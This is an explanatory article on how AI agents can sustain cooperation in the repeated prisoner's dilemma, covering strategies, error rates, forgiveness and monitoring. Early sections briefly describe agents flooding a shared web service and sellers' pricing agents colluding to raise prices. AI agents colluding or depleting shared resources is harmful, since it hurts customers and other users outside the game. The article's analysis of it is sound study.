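# Sustaining cooperation among AI agents that follow conditional strategies

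## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the rules agents can follow

An AI agent is a program that acts for a person or an organisation, for instance by booking, buying, bidding or fetching data. Agents that act for different people often have partly different aims, so one agent can gain at another's expense. A conditional strategy is a rule that bases an agent's next move on what the other agent has done, or on what it can learn about the other's program. Researchers mostly study such rules in the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation first had two colleagues play the game in 1950, a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later supplied the story behind the name, in which two prisoners each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay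 silent than if both confess.

### A single round

Suppose two travel companies each run an AI assistant that looks up fares through the same web service. The service slows down for everyone when it receives too many requests a minute. Each assistant can pace its requests (cooperate) or send as many as it can (defect). If both cooperate, each gets three useful answers a minute. If only one defects, it gets five and the other gets none. If both defect, the service nearly stalls and each gets one.

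The numbers are invented, but the situation is plausible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, lists web services among the shared resources that companies' agents could deplete. It also describes an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later.

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
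|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is the payoff to the agent on the left, and the second is the payoff to the other agent. Game theorists label the four payoffs T (the temptation to defect alone, here 5), R (the reward for mutual cooperation, 3), P (the punishment for mutual defection, 1) and S (the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating alone, 0). Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma, and the values here are the standard ones.

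If the other assistant paces itself, an assistant gets 5 by flooding and 3 by pacing itself. If the other floods, it gets 1 by flooding and 0 by pacing itself. Defecting is better in both cases, so game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The other assistant faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. This makes the game a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by defecting, or is at least tempted to defect, yet all do better if all cooperate.

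Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium of the single round. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. If both agents cooperate, either one gains 2 by switching to defection. If only one cooperates, it gains 1 by switching. If both defect, an agent that switches alone drops from 1 to 0.

The payoff table covers only the two players. If the travel assistants are replaced by two sellers' pricing programs, with "cooperate" meaning to keep the price high and "defect" meaning to undercut, the payoffs can keep the same order, but customers pay more when the agents cooperate. Mutual cooperation that harms others is called collusion, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* defines, for AI systems, as unwanted cooperation. Whether cooperation between agents is good therefore depends on how it affects people outside the game, and the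 same rules can produce it in either case.

### What repetition changes

The two travel assistants will meet again a minute later, and thousands of times after that. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same pair plays the round many times, and each agent adds up its payoffs. An agent that floods the service still gains 2 in that round. But the other agent can respond, and every later round of mutual defection gives each agent 1 instead of the 3 it would have received from mutual cooperation.

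How much those later losses weigh depends on how likely the later rounds are. The continuation probability, written δ, is the chance that another round follows the present one. At δ = 0.9 an agent can expect nine more rounds on average, at δ = 0.99 it can expect ninety-nine, and at δ = 0.1 it can expect about a ninth of one. In general the expected number of further rounds is δ/(1 − δ). A loss of 2 in the next round therefore counts as 2δ today, a loss in the round after that as 2δ², and so on. With δ near zero the game is practically a single round again. With δ high enough, at a threshold that depends on the payoffs and on the other agent's rule, the future losses outweigh the immediate gain. (Some authors write down the chance that the game stops, which is 1 − δ. The mathematics is also the same if δ stands for how much less an agent values a payoff one round later.)

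An uncertain ending matters because a known one allows an argument, called backward induction, for defecting in every round. Suppose both agents know that there will be exactly ten rounds. Nothing follows round ten, so both defect as they would in a single round. Since both will defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine, neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine, and both defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the agents need to know only an upper limit on the number of rounds, not the exact number. But each must also be sure that the other reasons this way, and stay sure even after the other has cooperated many times, contrary to the argument. With a constant δ the argument has no starting point, because no round is certain to be the last.

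These versions are strictly different games, and experimenters who test language models have to pick one, sometimes with a single sentence of the prompt. The prompt in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tells the model that there are ten rounds and which one it is playing. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) began with a prompt that mentions only "several rounds" and stated a probability of stopping in later versions.

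The repeated game usually also requires R to be larger than the average of T and S. Otherwise two agents could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily. With the standard values, taking turns earns each agent an average of 2.5 a round, less than the 3 from steady cooperation.

### The standard rules

*Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* defines a strategy in a repeated game as a rule that specifies whether to cooperate given the history of the game. Two strategies, always cooperate and always defect, ignore that history and are the usual benchmarks for other strategies.

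Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It became famous when it won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Generous tit-for-tat does the same, except that it answers a defection with cooperation some fixed share of the time. The share is a choice for the designer. A common one is the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P), a formula that goes back to Per Molander, who looked for the most forgiveness a player can afford before stingier players start to profit from it. At the standard values the two expressions come to 1/3 and 1/2, so the share is one third. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints 25% next to this formula, which does not follow from it.)

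Grim cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects forever. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a high payoff (5 or 3) and changes it after a low one (1 or 0). It therefore cooperates if the two players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) brought the rule to prominence in this game under the name Pavlov.

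Five rounds against always defect bring out how differently two of these rules can behave. Here is tit-for-tat, with C for cooperation, D for defection and the payoffs in brackets:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C (0) | D (1) | D (1) | D (1) | D (1) | 4 |
| Always defect | D (5) | D (1) | D (1) | D (1) | D (1) | 9 |

And here is win-stay, lose-shift:

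| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C (0) | D (1) | C (0) | D (1) | C (0) | 2 |
| Always defect | D (5) | D (1) | D (5) | D (1) | D (5) | 17 |

Against an agent that always defects, tit-for-tat does worse than its opponent only in the first round. Win-stay, lose-shift never gets a payoff high enough to make it repeat its move, so it alternates between cooperating and defecting, and the defector gets a payoff of 5 every other round.

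When any two of the five rules other than always defect play each other, both players cooperate throughout and score 15 each, because all five start with cooperation and none defects first. An observer of those games could not tell grim from always cooperate. To find out which rule an agent follows, the observer has to see what it does after a defection. This is one practical reason researchers still use the old rules as fixed opponents for language models. Another is that a fixed opponent behaves the same way towards every model, so differences in the results come from the models.

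### Five numbers for a rule

All six rules can be written in the same notation. A memory-one strategy depends only on the previous round, so five probabilities of cooperating describe it completely, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In the table below, CD means that the agent cooperated and the other defected, and g is the share of defections that generous tit-for-tat forgives.

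| Strategy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | g | 1 | g |
| Grim | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

There are 32 such strategies if every entry must be 0 or 1. Allowing values in between makes the number infinite, and most of these strategies have no name.

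The five numbers in the row for grim capture "defect for ever" only if players make no mistakes. The rule seems to require a memory of the whole game, but without mistakes a round of mutual cooperation can occur only if nobody has ever defected, so remembering the last round is enough. If mistakes are possible and both players cooperate by accident after many rounds of defection, the memory-one version starts cooperating again, while the original keeps defecting. Other rules can't be written in this notation at all. Tit-for-two-tats, for example, defects only after two defections in a row, so it needs two rounds of memory.

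The concept of a Nash equilibrium also applies to strategies for the whole repeated game. Two players that always defect are in equilibrium at any δ, because cooperating against a player that always defects only lowers a player's payoff, by 1 each round. Two players that always cooperate are never in equilibrium, because either could switch to always defecting and earn 5 in every round. Two players of tit-for-tat are in equilibrium if δ is high enough. Pal and colleagues call a single strategy a Nash equilibrium if no opponent can earn more against it than it earns against a copy of itself. Mutual defection and mutual cooperation can both be equilibria of the same repeated game, and the definition does not determine which one two agents will reach.

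### Two kinds of error

So far we have assumed that every agent makes the move it intends and sees other agents' moves correctly. Real software can fail in either way. The literature distinguishes these two kinds of error, and *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors* (Ioannou, 2013) includes both in one simulation.

In an implementation error, an agent makes the opposite move from the one it intended. For example, a fault in the travel assistant's retry code sends a burst of requests even though the assistant had decided to hold back. In a perception error, an agent misreads the other agent's move. For example, a network fault slows the service, and the assistant concludes that the other agent has flooded the service because it can judge that agent only by how quickly its own requests are answered.

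Suppose two players, A and B, both use tit-for-tat. Both cooperate in round one. In round two, A intends to cooperate but defects by mistake. B copies that defection in round three, while A copies B's cooperation from round two. In round four they swap roles, and they keep taking turns defecting until another error occurs. If A had cooperated in round two but B had misread the move as a defection, the moves from round three onwards would be the same.

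Implementation errors and perception errors differ in which agent can repair the damage. After an implementation error, A may know that its own move went wrong and could accept B's retaliation without responding in kind. After a perception error, the two agents have different records of the game, so A sees an unprovoked defection while B believes it is retaliating fairly.

The five numbers can represent implementation errors directly. If moves flip 1% of the time, a probability of 1 becomes 0.99 and a probability of 0 becomes 0.01, so every agent has at least a 1% chance of making either move. Misreading the other agent's move affects only conditional rules, because always cooperate and always defect ignore that move.

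### How an agent comes to have a rule

There are four ways an AI agent could come to follow one of the strategies in the table, and they differ in how much anyone can know about the strategy before the agents meet.

A person can write an agent's rule, as every entrant in Axelrod's tournaments did. A programmer does the same by making the travel assistant halve its request rate whenever the service slows down. Because the rule is written out, a mathematician can read it and work out what the agent will do in any situation.

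A learning algorithm can find the rule an agent follows. The programmer fixes only the rule's general form, such as a lookup table of recent moves, a small neural network or a machine with a handful of internal states. The algorithm plays many games and adjusts the numbers inside that form to raise the score. The resulting rule depends on the opponents the algorithm trained against, and its move at a particular moment can be hard to predict. Researchers often have to infer the rule from the moves. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes earlier work that did so with the Strategy Frequency Estimation Method, which starts from a list of candidate rules and estimates what share of the players follows each.

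A large language model can pick each move after receiving the rules, the payoffs and some record of past rounds as text. In the first experiment of Pal and colleagues, the options are called L and R to avoid the loaded words "cooperate" and "defect", and the prompt demands a single letter without an explanation. The strategy is a tendency in the model's answers rather than a written rule. The experimenters estimate it by asking the same question many times for the opening round and for each possible outcome of the previous round. This gives them the five numbers, which strictly apply only to that wording of the prompt.

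A language model can also write the rule as code, which then plays without the model. Pal and colleagues describe an experiment by Willis and colleagues in which the researchers ask a model for an aggressive, neutral or cooperative strategy. The model describes one in ordinary language, then turns the description into a Python function. The term "language-model agent" covers both this case and the one in which the model picks every move. Unlike a finished function, a model that chooses afresh each round can respond to something not mentioned in its prompt. But anyone who has the function's code, including the other agent, can read it before the first round.

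## Mathematical results on repeated play, with and without errors

Anyone who can read an agent's rule can calculate whether an opponent would gain by breaking off mutual cooperation with it. The answer depends on the payoffs and the continuation probability δ, and it changes when agents make mistakes.

### How likely the next round has to be

Suppose two grim players cooperate. Each expects R from this round, δR from the next, δ²R from the one after, and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A player that defects gets T now and P in every later round, a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Defecting doesn't pay if

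R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

At the standard payoffs, the minimum δ is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2, so each round must be followed by at least one more on average. Delaying defection doesn't help, because with a constant δ the rest of the game looks the same from every round.

Tit-for-tat punishes less, and this gives an opponent one more option. Since the rule looks only at the opponent's last move, the opponent has three plans to compare: cooperate throughout, defect throughout, or alternate between the two. Defecting throughout earns the same as it does against grim, so the threshold of 1/2 applies again. Alternating earns T, S, T, S and so on, which adds up to (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). This is no better than steady cooperation if

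δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 at the standard payoffs.

Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, therefore gives the threshold for tit-for-tat as the larger of the two fractions. At δ = 0.6, for example, a player facing tit-for-tat earns 7.5 from steady cooperation, 6.5 from permanent defection and about 7.8 from alternating between defection and cooperation. At this value, tit-for-tat deters permanent defection but not defection every other round.

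A player that defects against win-stay, lose-shift gets T, and the rule responds by switching to defection. If the player defects again, both get P, and the rule goes back to cooperating. So a defector collects T + δP over two rounds, where a cooperator collects R + δR, and cooperation holds only if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P), which is exactly 1 at the standard payoffs.

No continuation probability below 1 is high enough. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, use the same condition. The result depends heavily on the size of the temptation, as a comparison with T = 4 brings out:

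| Rule that both players follow | Lowest δ at T = 5 | Lowest δ at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Despite the failure at T = 5, the rule took over in more than 80% of 40 runs in the evolutionary simulations in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*. But the winner was not quite the pure rule. In one run that Brembs reproduces, it cooperated after mutual defection with probability 0.946 rather than 1. At the standard payoffs, a player that always defects averages exactly 3 a round against the pure rule, as much as a cooperator does. Against the version in that run, it averages about 2.94, so defecting earns less than cooperating.

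### Cooperation is one equilibrium among many

The thresholds are special cases of a more general result, the folk theorem. If some pattern of moves gives each player an average payoff above 1, the amount it can secure by always defecting, then some Nash equilibrium produces the same average payoffs when δ is close enough to 1. In the simplest proof, both players follow the pattern and defect for ever if either departs from it.

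The pattern can be unfair. Suppose A defects every other round while B always cooperates, so that A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. If B ever refuses, both defect from then on and B gets 1 a round. At δ = 0.9, neither player gains by deviating, and B does badly even though both players follow conditional rules.

Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every δ. As Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber point out in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, folk theorems therefore show that cooperation is possible without predicting that it will happen. Which equilibrium the players reach depends on something outside the theorem, such as a designer's choice, a training process or the players' expectations of each other.

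Complexity costs can reduce the set of equilibria. In *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, Muhammad and Joseph (2026) treat each strategy as a machine with a number of internal states and subtract a running cost for each state. Grim needs two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing. Against another grim player the punishing state is never used, so a player gains by dropping it and always cooperating. Two grim players are therefore not in equilibrium at any positive cost, and once one of them drops the punishing state, the other can exploit it. Muhammad and Joseph prove that every positive cost removes some payoffs that players could reach when states were free, and they calculate how high the cost can go before eventual mutual cooperation is no longer possible in a Nash equilibrium.

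A known last round harms cooperation more, because backward induction can start from it. Two grim players who cooperate for ten rounds earn 30 each. If A defects in round ten, it earns 27 + 5 = 32. If B expects this, it does best to defect from round nine, which earns it 24 + 5 + 1 = 30 instead of the 28 it would get by waiting until round ten. If both players repeat this reasoning back to round one, they defect in every round and earn 10 each.

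### One mistaken defection

So far, players have defected only on purpose. Now suppose A intends to cooperate in round two but defects by mistake, and both players see the move correctly. Each cell below gives A's move, then B's.

| Rule that both players follow | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | CC | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC |
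| Grim | CC | DC | DD | DD | DD | DD |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | CC | DC | DD | CC | CC | CC |

The tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating, and the grim players never cooperate again. (The table uses the memory-one version of grim. A player that remembers only the other's defections would cooperate once more in round three and defect from round four.) The win-stay, lose-shift players recover in two rounds. A defects again after receiving a payoff of 5, while B switches to defection after receiving 0. The low payoff from mutual defection then makes both switch back to cooperation.

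B bears the loss from this repair. Over rounds two and three, A gets 5 + 1 = 6, the same as from two rounds of cooperation, while B gets 0 + 1 = 1. The threshold is 1 because A loses nothing.

Win-stay, lose-shift also needs simultaneous moves to recover from an error. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, shows that when players take turns, one error sends two win-stay, lose-shift players into a repeating cycle of six moves, and they never return to steady cooperation. According to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (2022), every stable cooperative memory-one strategy for the alternating game with errors has to randomise after mutual defection. A designer therefore needs to know whether two agents move simultaneously or take turns.

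Errors keep occurring, so the long run matters more than a single trace. Let ε be the rate of implementation errors, and let x be the chance that a tit-for-tat player cooperates in a given round. In the next round the other player cooperates if it copies a cooperation correctly or copies a defection incorrectly. The chance of that is

(1 − ε)x + ε(1 − x) = ε + (1 − 2ε)x.

In the long run this must equal x, and for any ε between 0 and 1/2 the only solution is x = 1/2. Two tit-for-tat players therefore end up cooperating half the time, and all four outcomes become equally common. Each player then averages (R + S + T + P)/4 = 2.25. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* (2020) notes that two players choosing their moves at random do just as well.

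A lower error rate delays the fall in cooperation but doesn't change the level it eventually reaches. The delay is easy to miss because *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) summarises the result as a drastic deterioration at arbitrarily low noise. The cooperation rate in round t is 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)^t/2. With an error rate ε of 0.01, it is 91% in round 10, 75% in round 34 and 57% in round 100. If the game lasts ten rounds on average, about 92% of all moves are cooperative, and if it lasts a hundred, about 66% are. Tit-for-tat is therefore tolerable for short relationships with few errors but poor for two programs that interact every minute for a year.

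The calculation generalizes to any pair of memory-one strategies. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) replaces each probability p in the strategy with (1 − 2ε)p + ε and solves for the long-run frequencies of the four outcomes. With errors, these frequencies are unique and don't depend on the first moves, whereas two deterministic players who make no errors settle into a cycle that can depend on their first moves.

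Two grim players who each err with probability ε are in mutual cooperation with probability ε/2, because one error by either player ends it and only a simultaneous error by both restores it. At ε = 0.01, that is one round in 200. Two players using win-stay, lose-shift always intend the same move, since each looks only at whether their moves matched in the previous round. Their moves fail to match only when exactly one player errs. The cooperation rate is about 97% at ε = 0.01 and 76% at ε = 0.1.

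### How much to forgive

Generous tit-for-tat follows the same simple rule as tit-for-tat, except that it leaves a share g of the opponent's defections unanswered. Two kinds of opponent limit how large g can be.

An opponent that always defects receives cooperation a share g of the time and averages gT + (1 − g)P. It does no better than a cooperator if g ≤ (R − P)/(T − P), which is 1/2. An opponent that defects once and then returns to cooperation gains T − R immediately. In the next round it faces retaliation with probability 1 − g, and loses R − S if that happens. It gains nothing overall from the defection if (1 − g)(R − S) ≥ T − R, or g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), which is 1/3. Generous tit-for-tat usually sets g to the smaller limit, 1/3.

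This calculation assumes that another round always follows. If the game may end first, the threat of retaliation deters less, and the limit falls from 1/3 to 1 − (T − R)/(δ(R − S)), where δ is the probability of another round. At δ = 0.9 the limit is about 26%. At δ = 2/3 it is zero, which means playing plain tit-for-tat. An agent that forgives a third of defections is therefore slightly too generous for any game that might end.

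To see what generosity achieves, let q be the chance that a player cooperates after it sees a defection. The player does so if it forgives and carries out the move correctly, or if it means to retaliate and errs:

q = g(1 − ε) + (1 − g)ε.

After the other player cooperates, it cooperates with probability 1 − ε. If x is again the long-run cooperation rate, then x = (1 − ε)x + q(1 − x), which gives x = q/(q + ε). With g = 1/3, this is about 97% at ε = 0.01 and 79% at ε = 0.1. With g = 0, q = ε and the rate is 50%, the same as for tit-for-tat.

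| Rule that both players follow | Long-run cooperation, ε = 0.01 | Long-run cooperation, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grim (memory-one) | 1.5% | 14% |
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 50% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 97% | 76% |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/3 | 97% | 79% |

A small amount of forgiveness produces most of the improvement. With g = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the formula already gives about 92% cooperation. A cautious designer who forgives one defection in ten gives up five percentage points of cooperation and gets much more protection against defectors.

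*The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves that this advantage holds more broadly. It calls a memory-one strategy generous if the strategy has some chance of cooperating after any defection by the other player. Two generous strategies end in mutual cooperation from any starting state if each also meets a condition that stops the other from gaining more than the reward for mutual cooperation. Grim and tit-for-tat meet this condition but are not generous, so two players who both use grim, or both use tit-for-tat, can fail to reach mutual cooperation.

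The right level of generosity, g, changes when an agent plays several opponents at once and how one treats it affects how it behaves towards another. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* calculates the largest g at which a group of generous players still does at least as well as a single player that always defects. This maximum falls with more spillover between games and with more neighbours per player. The g that gives the cooperators their largest advantage over the defector is zero without spillover, then rises and later falls as spillover increases. So an assistant that confuses one company's agent with another's can't solve the problem just by forgiving more.

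In an experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, people cooperated more when a cooperative equilibrium existed, but they still defected often. The 384 participants played for money with δ = 7/8, and in most sessions each move had a 1/8 chance of being switched to its opposite. Cooperating cost a player c and gave the other b, so T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. In the noisy versions with a cooperative equilibrium, people cooperated in 49 to 61% of moves, compared with 32% in the version where always defecting was the only equilibrium.

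Few of the players used tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift. Many waited for a second or third defection before they retaliated. After a partner's first defection they cooperated 63 to 77% of the time in the noisy games that supported cooperation, compared with 13 to 42% in similar games without errors. A player who waits for a second defection treats an isolated one as a probable accident, which a rule with a memory of one round can't do.

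The experiment also illustrates how errors raise the δ needed to sustain win-stay, lose-shift. For these payoffs, the rule is an equilibrium without errors when δ ≥ c/(b − c), which is 0.67 when b is 2.5 times c. With errors, the condition becomes δ ≥ c/((b − c)(1 − 2ε)²), because either player's error can hide a deliberate defection or look like one. At ε = 1/8, the threshold rises to 1.19, which cannot be met because δ cannot exceed 1. When b is four times c, the threshold at the same error rate is 0.59, well below the experiment's δ of 7/8. Fudenberg and colleagues likewise found that the rule was an equilibrium of their noisiest game only when b was four times c.

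### Rules that fix the other player's payoff

Generosity limits what an opponent can gain, but some memory-one strategies completely determine the opponent's average payoff. Boerlijst and colleagues call them equalizers and prove that they exist for every value between P and R at the standard payoffs. One equalizer that holds the opponent's average at 2 cooperates with probability 2/3 after CC, 0 after CD, 2/3 after DC and 1/3 after DD. Against an opponent that always cooperates, it cooperates two thirds of the time, so the opponent averages 2/3 × 3 = 2. Against one that always defects, it cooperates a quarter of the time, so the opponent averages 1/4 × 5 + 3/4 × 1 = 2.

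Equalizers belong to a larger family, the zero-determinant strategies, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. The name refers to a determinant in the calculation of long-run payoffs, which the strategy forces to zero. Each of these strategies enforces a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the opponent does. Tit-for-tat is a simple case, because in a long game without errors it forces the two averages to be equal.

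An extortionate version ensures that its own gain above P is a fixed multiple of the opponent's. With a multiple of three and the standard payoffs, one such strategy cooperates with probabilities 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0 after CC, CD, DC and DD. An opponent that always cooperates then averages 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73. The opponent cannot do better against this strategy, so an opponent that simply maximises its own score will always cooperate.

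Extortion works badly between similar agents, however. If two players each demand three times the other's gain over P, both demands can be met only if both gains are zero, so both players get P. Generous zero-determinant strategies apply the same idea to shortfalls from R. A player using one accepts a larger shortfall than its opponent's, so two such players both get R.

People often refuse to give in to extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, thirty people played against programs with extortionate strategies and thirty against programs with generous ones. The players cooperated 34% of the time against extortion and 68% against generosity, and the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. The theorem guarantees the relationship between the two payoffs, but the opponent decides how large the payoffs are.

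### Why errors can make a rule stable

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can earn more by switching strategies alone, but a different strategy may earn just as much. Such ties matter in a population where agents copy whatever earns most, because copying may not eliminate a strategy that ties with the common one. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, selection removes every rare alternative. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no deterministic strategy has this property when future rounds are likely enough and players make no mistakes.

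Brembs illustrates the argument with tit-for-tat. Suppose everyone uses it except a few players who use tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. Neither rule defects first, so they play identically and earn the same. Then add a few players of suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with a defection and then copies the other player's last move. Against them, tit-for-tat falls into alternating retaliation and earns 0, 5, 0, 5, while tit-for-two-tats overlooks the first defection and earns 0, 3, 3, 3. If δ is above 2/3, tit-for-two-tats does better and spreads. For any other deterministic rule, too, some similar rule and some third rule can together displace it.

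The argument needs situations that never arise when the common rule plays itself, because nearly identical rules can differ there without scoring lower. If every move has some chance of going wrong, every sequence of moves will eventually occur, and a rule that responds badly to one will score lower. Boyd's *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) showed that a deterministic rule can then be stable, provided it is the only best response to itself after every possible history. Always defecting meets this condition, as does a modified form of tit-for-tat.

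Plain tit-for-tat fails this test. Suppose B has just defected by mistake and A must decide whether to retaliate. Retaliating starts the alternating pattern, worth (T + δS)/(1 − δ²) to A, while cooperating once restores mutual cooperation, worth R/(1 − δ). Comparing these same two values gave the threshold of 2/3, so any δ high enough to deter deliberate alternation also makes A prefer to forgive. A would therefore rather not carry out the retaliation that supports cooperation.

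*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds a matching result for a pair of learning agents that remember one round. When the agents rarely try random moves, only three strategies can be best responses to themselves in every state: always defect, grim, and win-stay, lose-shift. Tit-for-tat never is. In the paper's example, where the benefit is four times the cost, grim loses this property if agents value the future highly and still make occasional random moves, while win-stay, lose-shift keeps it. Errors therefore rule out some cooperative strategies and support others, but they don't eliminate permanent defection.

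### Contrition

Contrite tit-for-tat, which Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, is the modified tit-for-tat that survives. It assigns each player a good or bad standing. A player is in good standing if it cooperated in the last round, or if it was in good standing and defected against a player in bad standing. Any other defection puts it in bad standing. A player using this strategy cooperates unless its own standing is good and the other player's is bad.

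Suppose again that A defects by mistake in round two and falls into bad standing. In round three B defects but keeps its good standing, because A's bad standing justifies the defection. A cooperates in the same round, which restores its own good standing, and both cooperate in round four. Each player gets 5 in total over rounds two and three instead of 6, so they share the loss equally, whereas under win-stay, lose-shift B bears all of it. Each isolated error produces two defections, including the error itself, compared with three under win-stay, lose-shift and an average of three under generous tit-for-tat.

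Under this rule, an agent also doesn't gain by defecting on purpose and then accepting punishment as if it had been an error, provided δ is above 2/3. It gets T + δS over two rounds, which is less than the R + δR it would get by cooperating. In simulations by Boerlijst and colleagues with T = 5.5 and a 0.1% rate of implementation errors, 79 of 100 populations that began with only defectors ended up with contrite tit-for-tat or close relatives of it. The other 21 ended up with a second rule based on standing.

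An agent can't replace standing with a longer list of recent moves, because when two players have been taking turns defecting, only the one that started is in the wrong, and that first defection may be further back than any fixed-length memory covers. Gevers, in *Effects of Noise on Cooperation in Harsh Environments*, describes a practical version of standing with three states (content, provoked and contrite). A program needs to store only its current state, but it has to keep updating it correctly.

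Perception errors break the rule at exactly this point. Suppose both players cooperate in round two but A misreads B's move as a defection:

| | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's move | C | D | C | D |
| B's move | C | C | D | C |
| What A believes | B defected without cause | A punished B fairly | B defected without cause | A punished B fairly |
| What B believes | Both cooperated | A defected without cause | B punished A fairly | A defected without cause |

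Neither player is contrite, because each player's own record shows that it has done nothing wrong. They take turns defecting until another error interrupts them, and each averages (T + S)/2 = 2.5 per round, as two tit-for-tat players would.

Rules that depend less on blame recover better from misreadings. Under win-stay, lose-shift, A defects alone after misreading a move, then both players defect, and both cooperate again three rounds after the mistake. Generous tit-for-tat also recovers, as soon as one player happens to forgive. Boerlijst and colleagues construct another rule, prudent Pavlov, which resumes cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. It corrects both kinds of error, and the extra round of punishment makes it stable if R + δR + δ²R > T + δP + δ²P. At the standard payoffs, this holds for δ above about 0.62, whereas plain win-stay, lose-shift is not stable at any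 δ. However, an opponent that always defects can exploit prudent Pavlov every third round.

### When the agents have different records

Economists classify repeated games by what players can observe, which they call monitoring. Under perfect monitoring, players see each other's moves. Under public monitoring, they all see the same signal about those moves, and it may be wrong. Under private monitoring, each player gets its own signal and doesn't know what the others received.

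Errors in a shared record cause fairly little trouble. Suppose the web service from the earlier example publishes a log of each assistant's requests, and the log is sometimes wrong. Both assistants read the same false entry, so they can follow a shared rule that both send as much as they can for the next five minutes, then both go back to pacing themselves. The punishment is sometimes undeserved, but the assistants start and end it together. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved a folk theorem for public monitoring in 1994, provided that the signals distinguish well enough between different players' deviations.

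Without the log, each assistant sees only its own response times. Suppose both are meant to cooperate, and a slow response suggests to B that A has flooded the service. If B expects A to follow the agreement, B should conclude that the signal was probably false. B also has reason to think that A noticed nothing and would see retaliation as an unprovoked attack, so B does better not to retaliate. But if B never retaliates after a bad signal, A can flood the service without consequence. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, traces the mathematical difficulty of these games to the lack of common information.

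If A's strategy leaves B equally well off whatever B does next, as an equalizer would, B doesn't need to work out what A saw. B can therefore follow a strategy that does the same for A. Economists call the result a belief-free equilibrium. Sugaya (2011), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, credits two papers from 2002 with using this approach to prove a folk theorem for the two-player prisoner's dilemma with almost perfect monitoring.

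Sugaya's proof drops the requirement of near-perfect signals. It divides the game into long review phases. In each phase, a player follows either a generous or a harsh strategy, and is indifferent between them at the start. If a player's record over the whole phase is bad, the other player is more likely to be harsh in the next one. Long phases help because an unusual number of slow responses is much stronger evidence of what the other agent did than a single slow response. The players also pass messages through their moves, so they need no separate channel.

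The theorem requires signals with enough distinct values, which in the 2011 proof means at least six for two players with two moves each. An assistant that sorts response times into six bands could meet this requirement, but the theorem doesn't cover one that records only "fast" or "slow". The published version, Sugaya (2022), states the result for two players, again without requiring communication. So private records don't make cooperation impossible for sufficiently patient players, even when the signals are poor.

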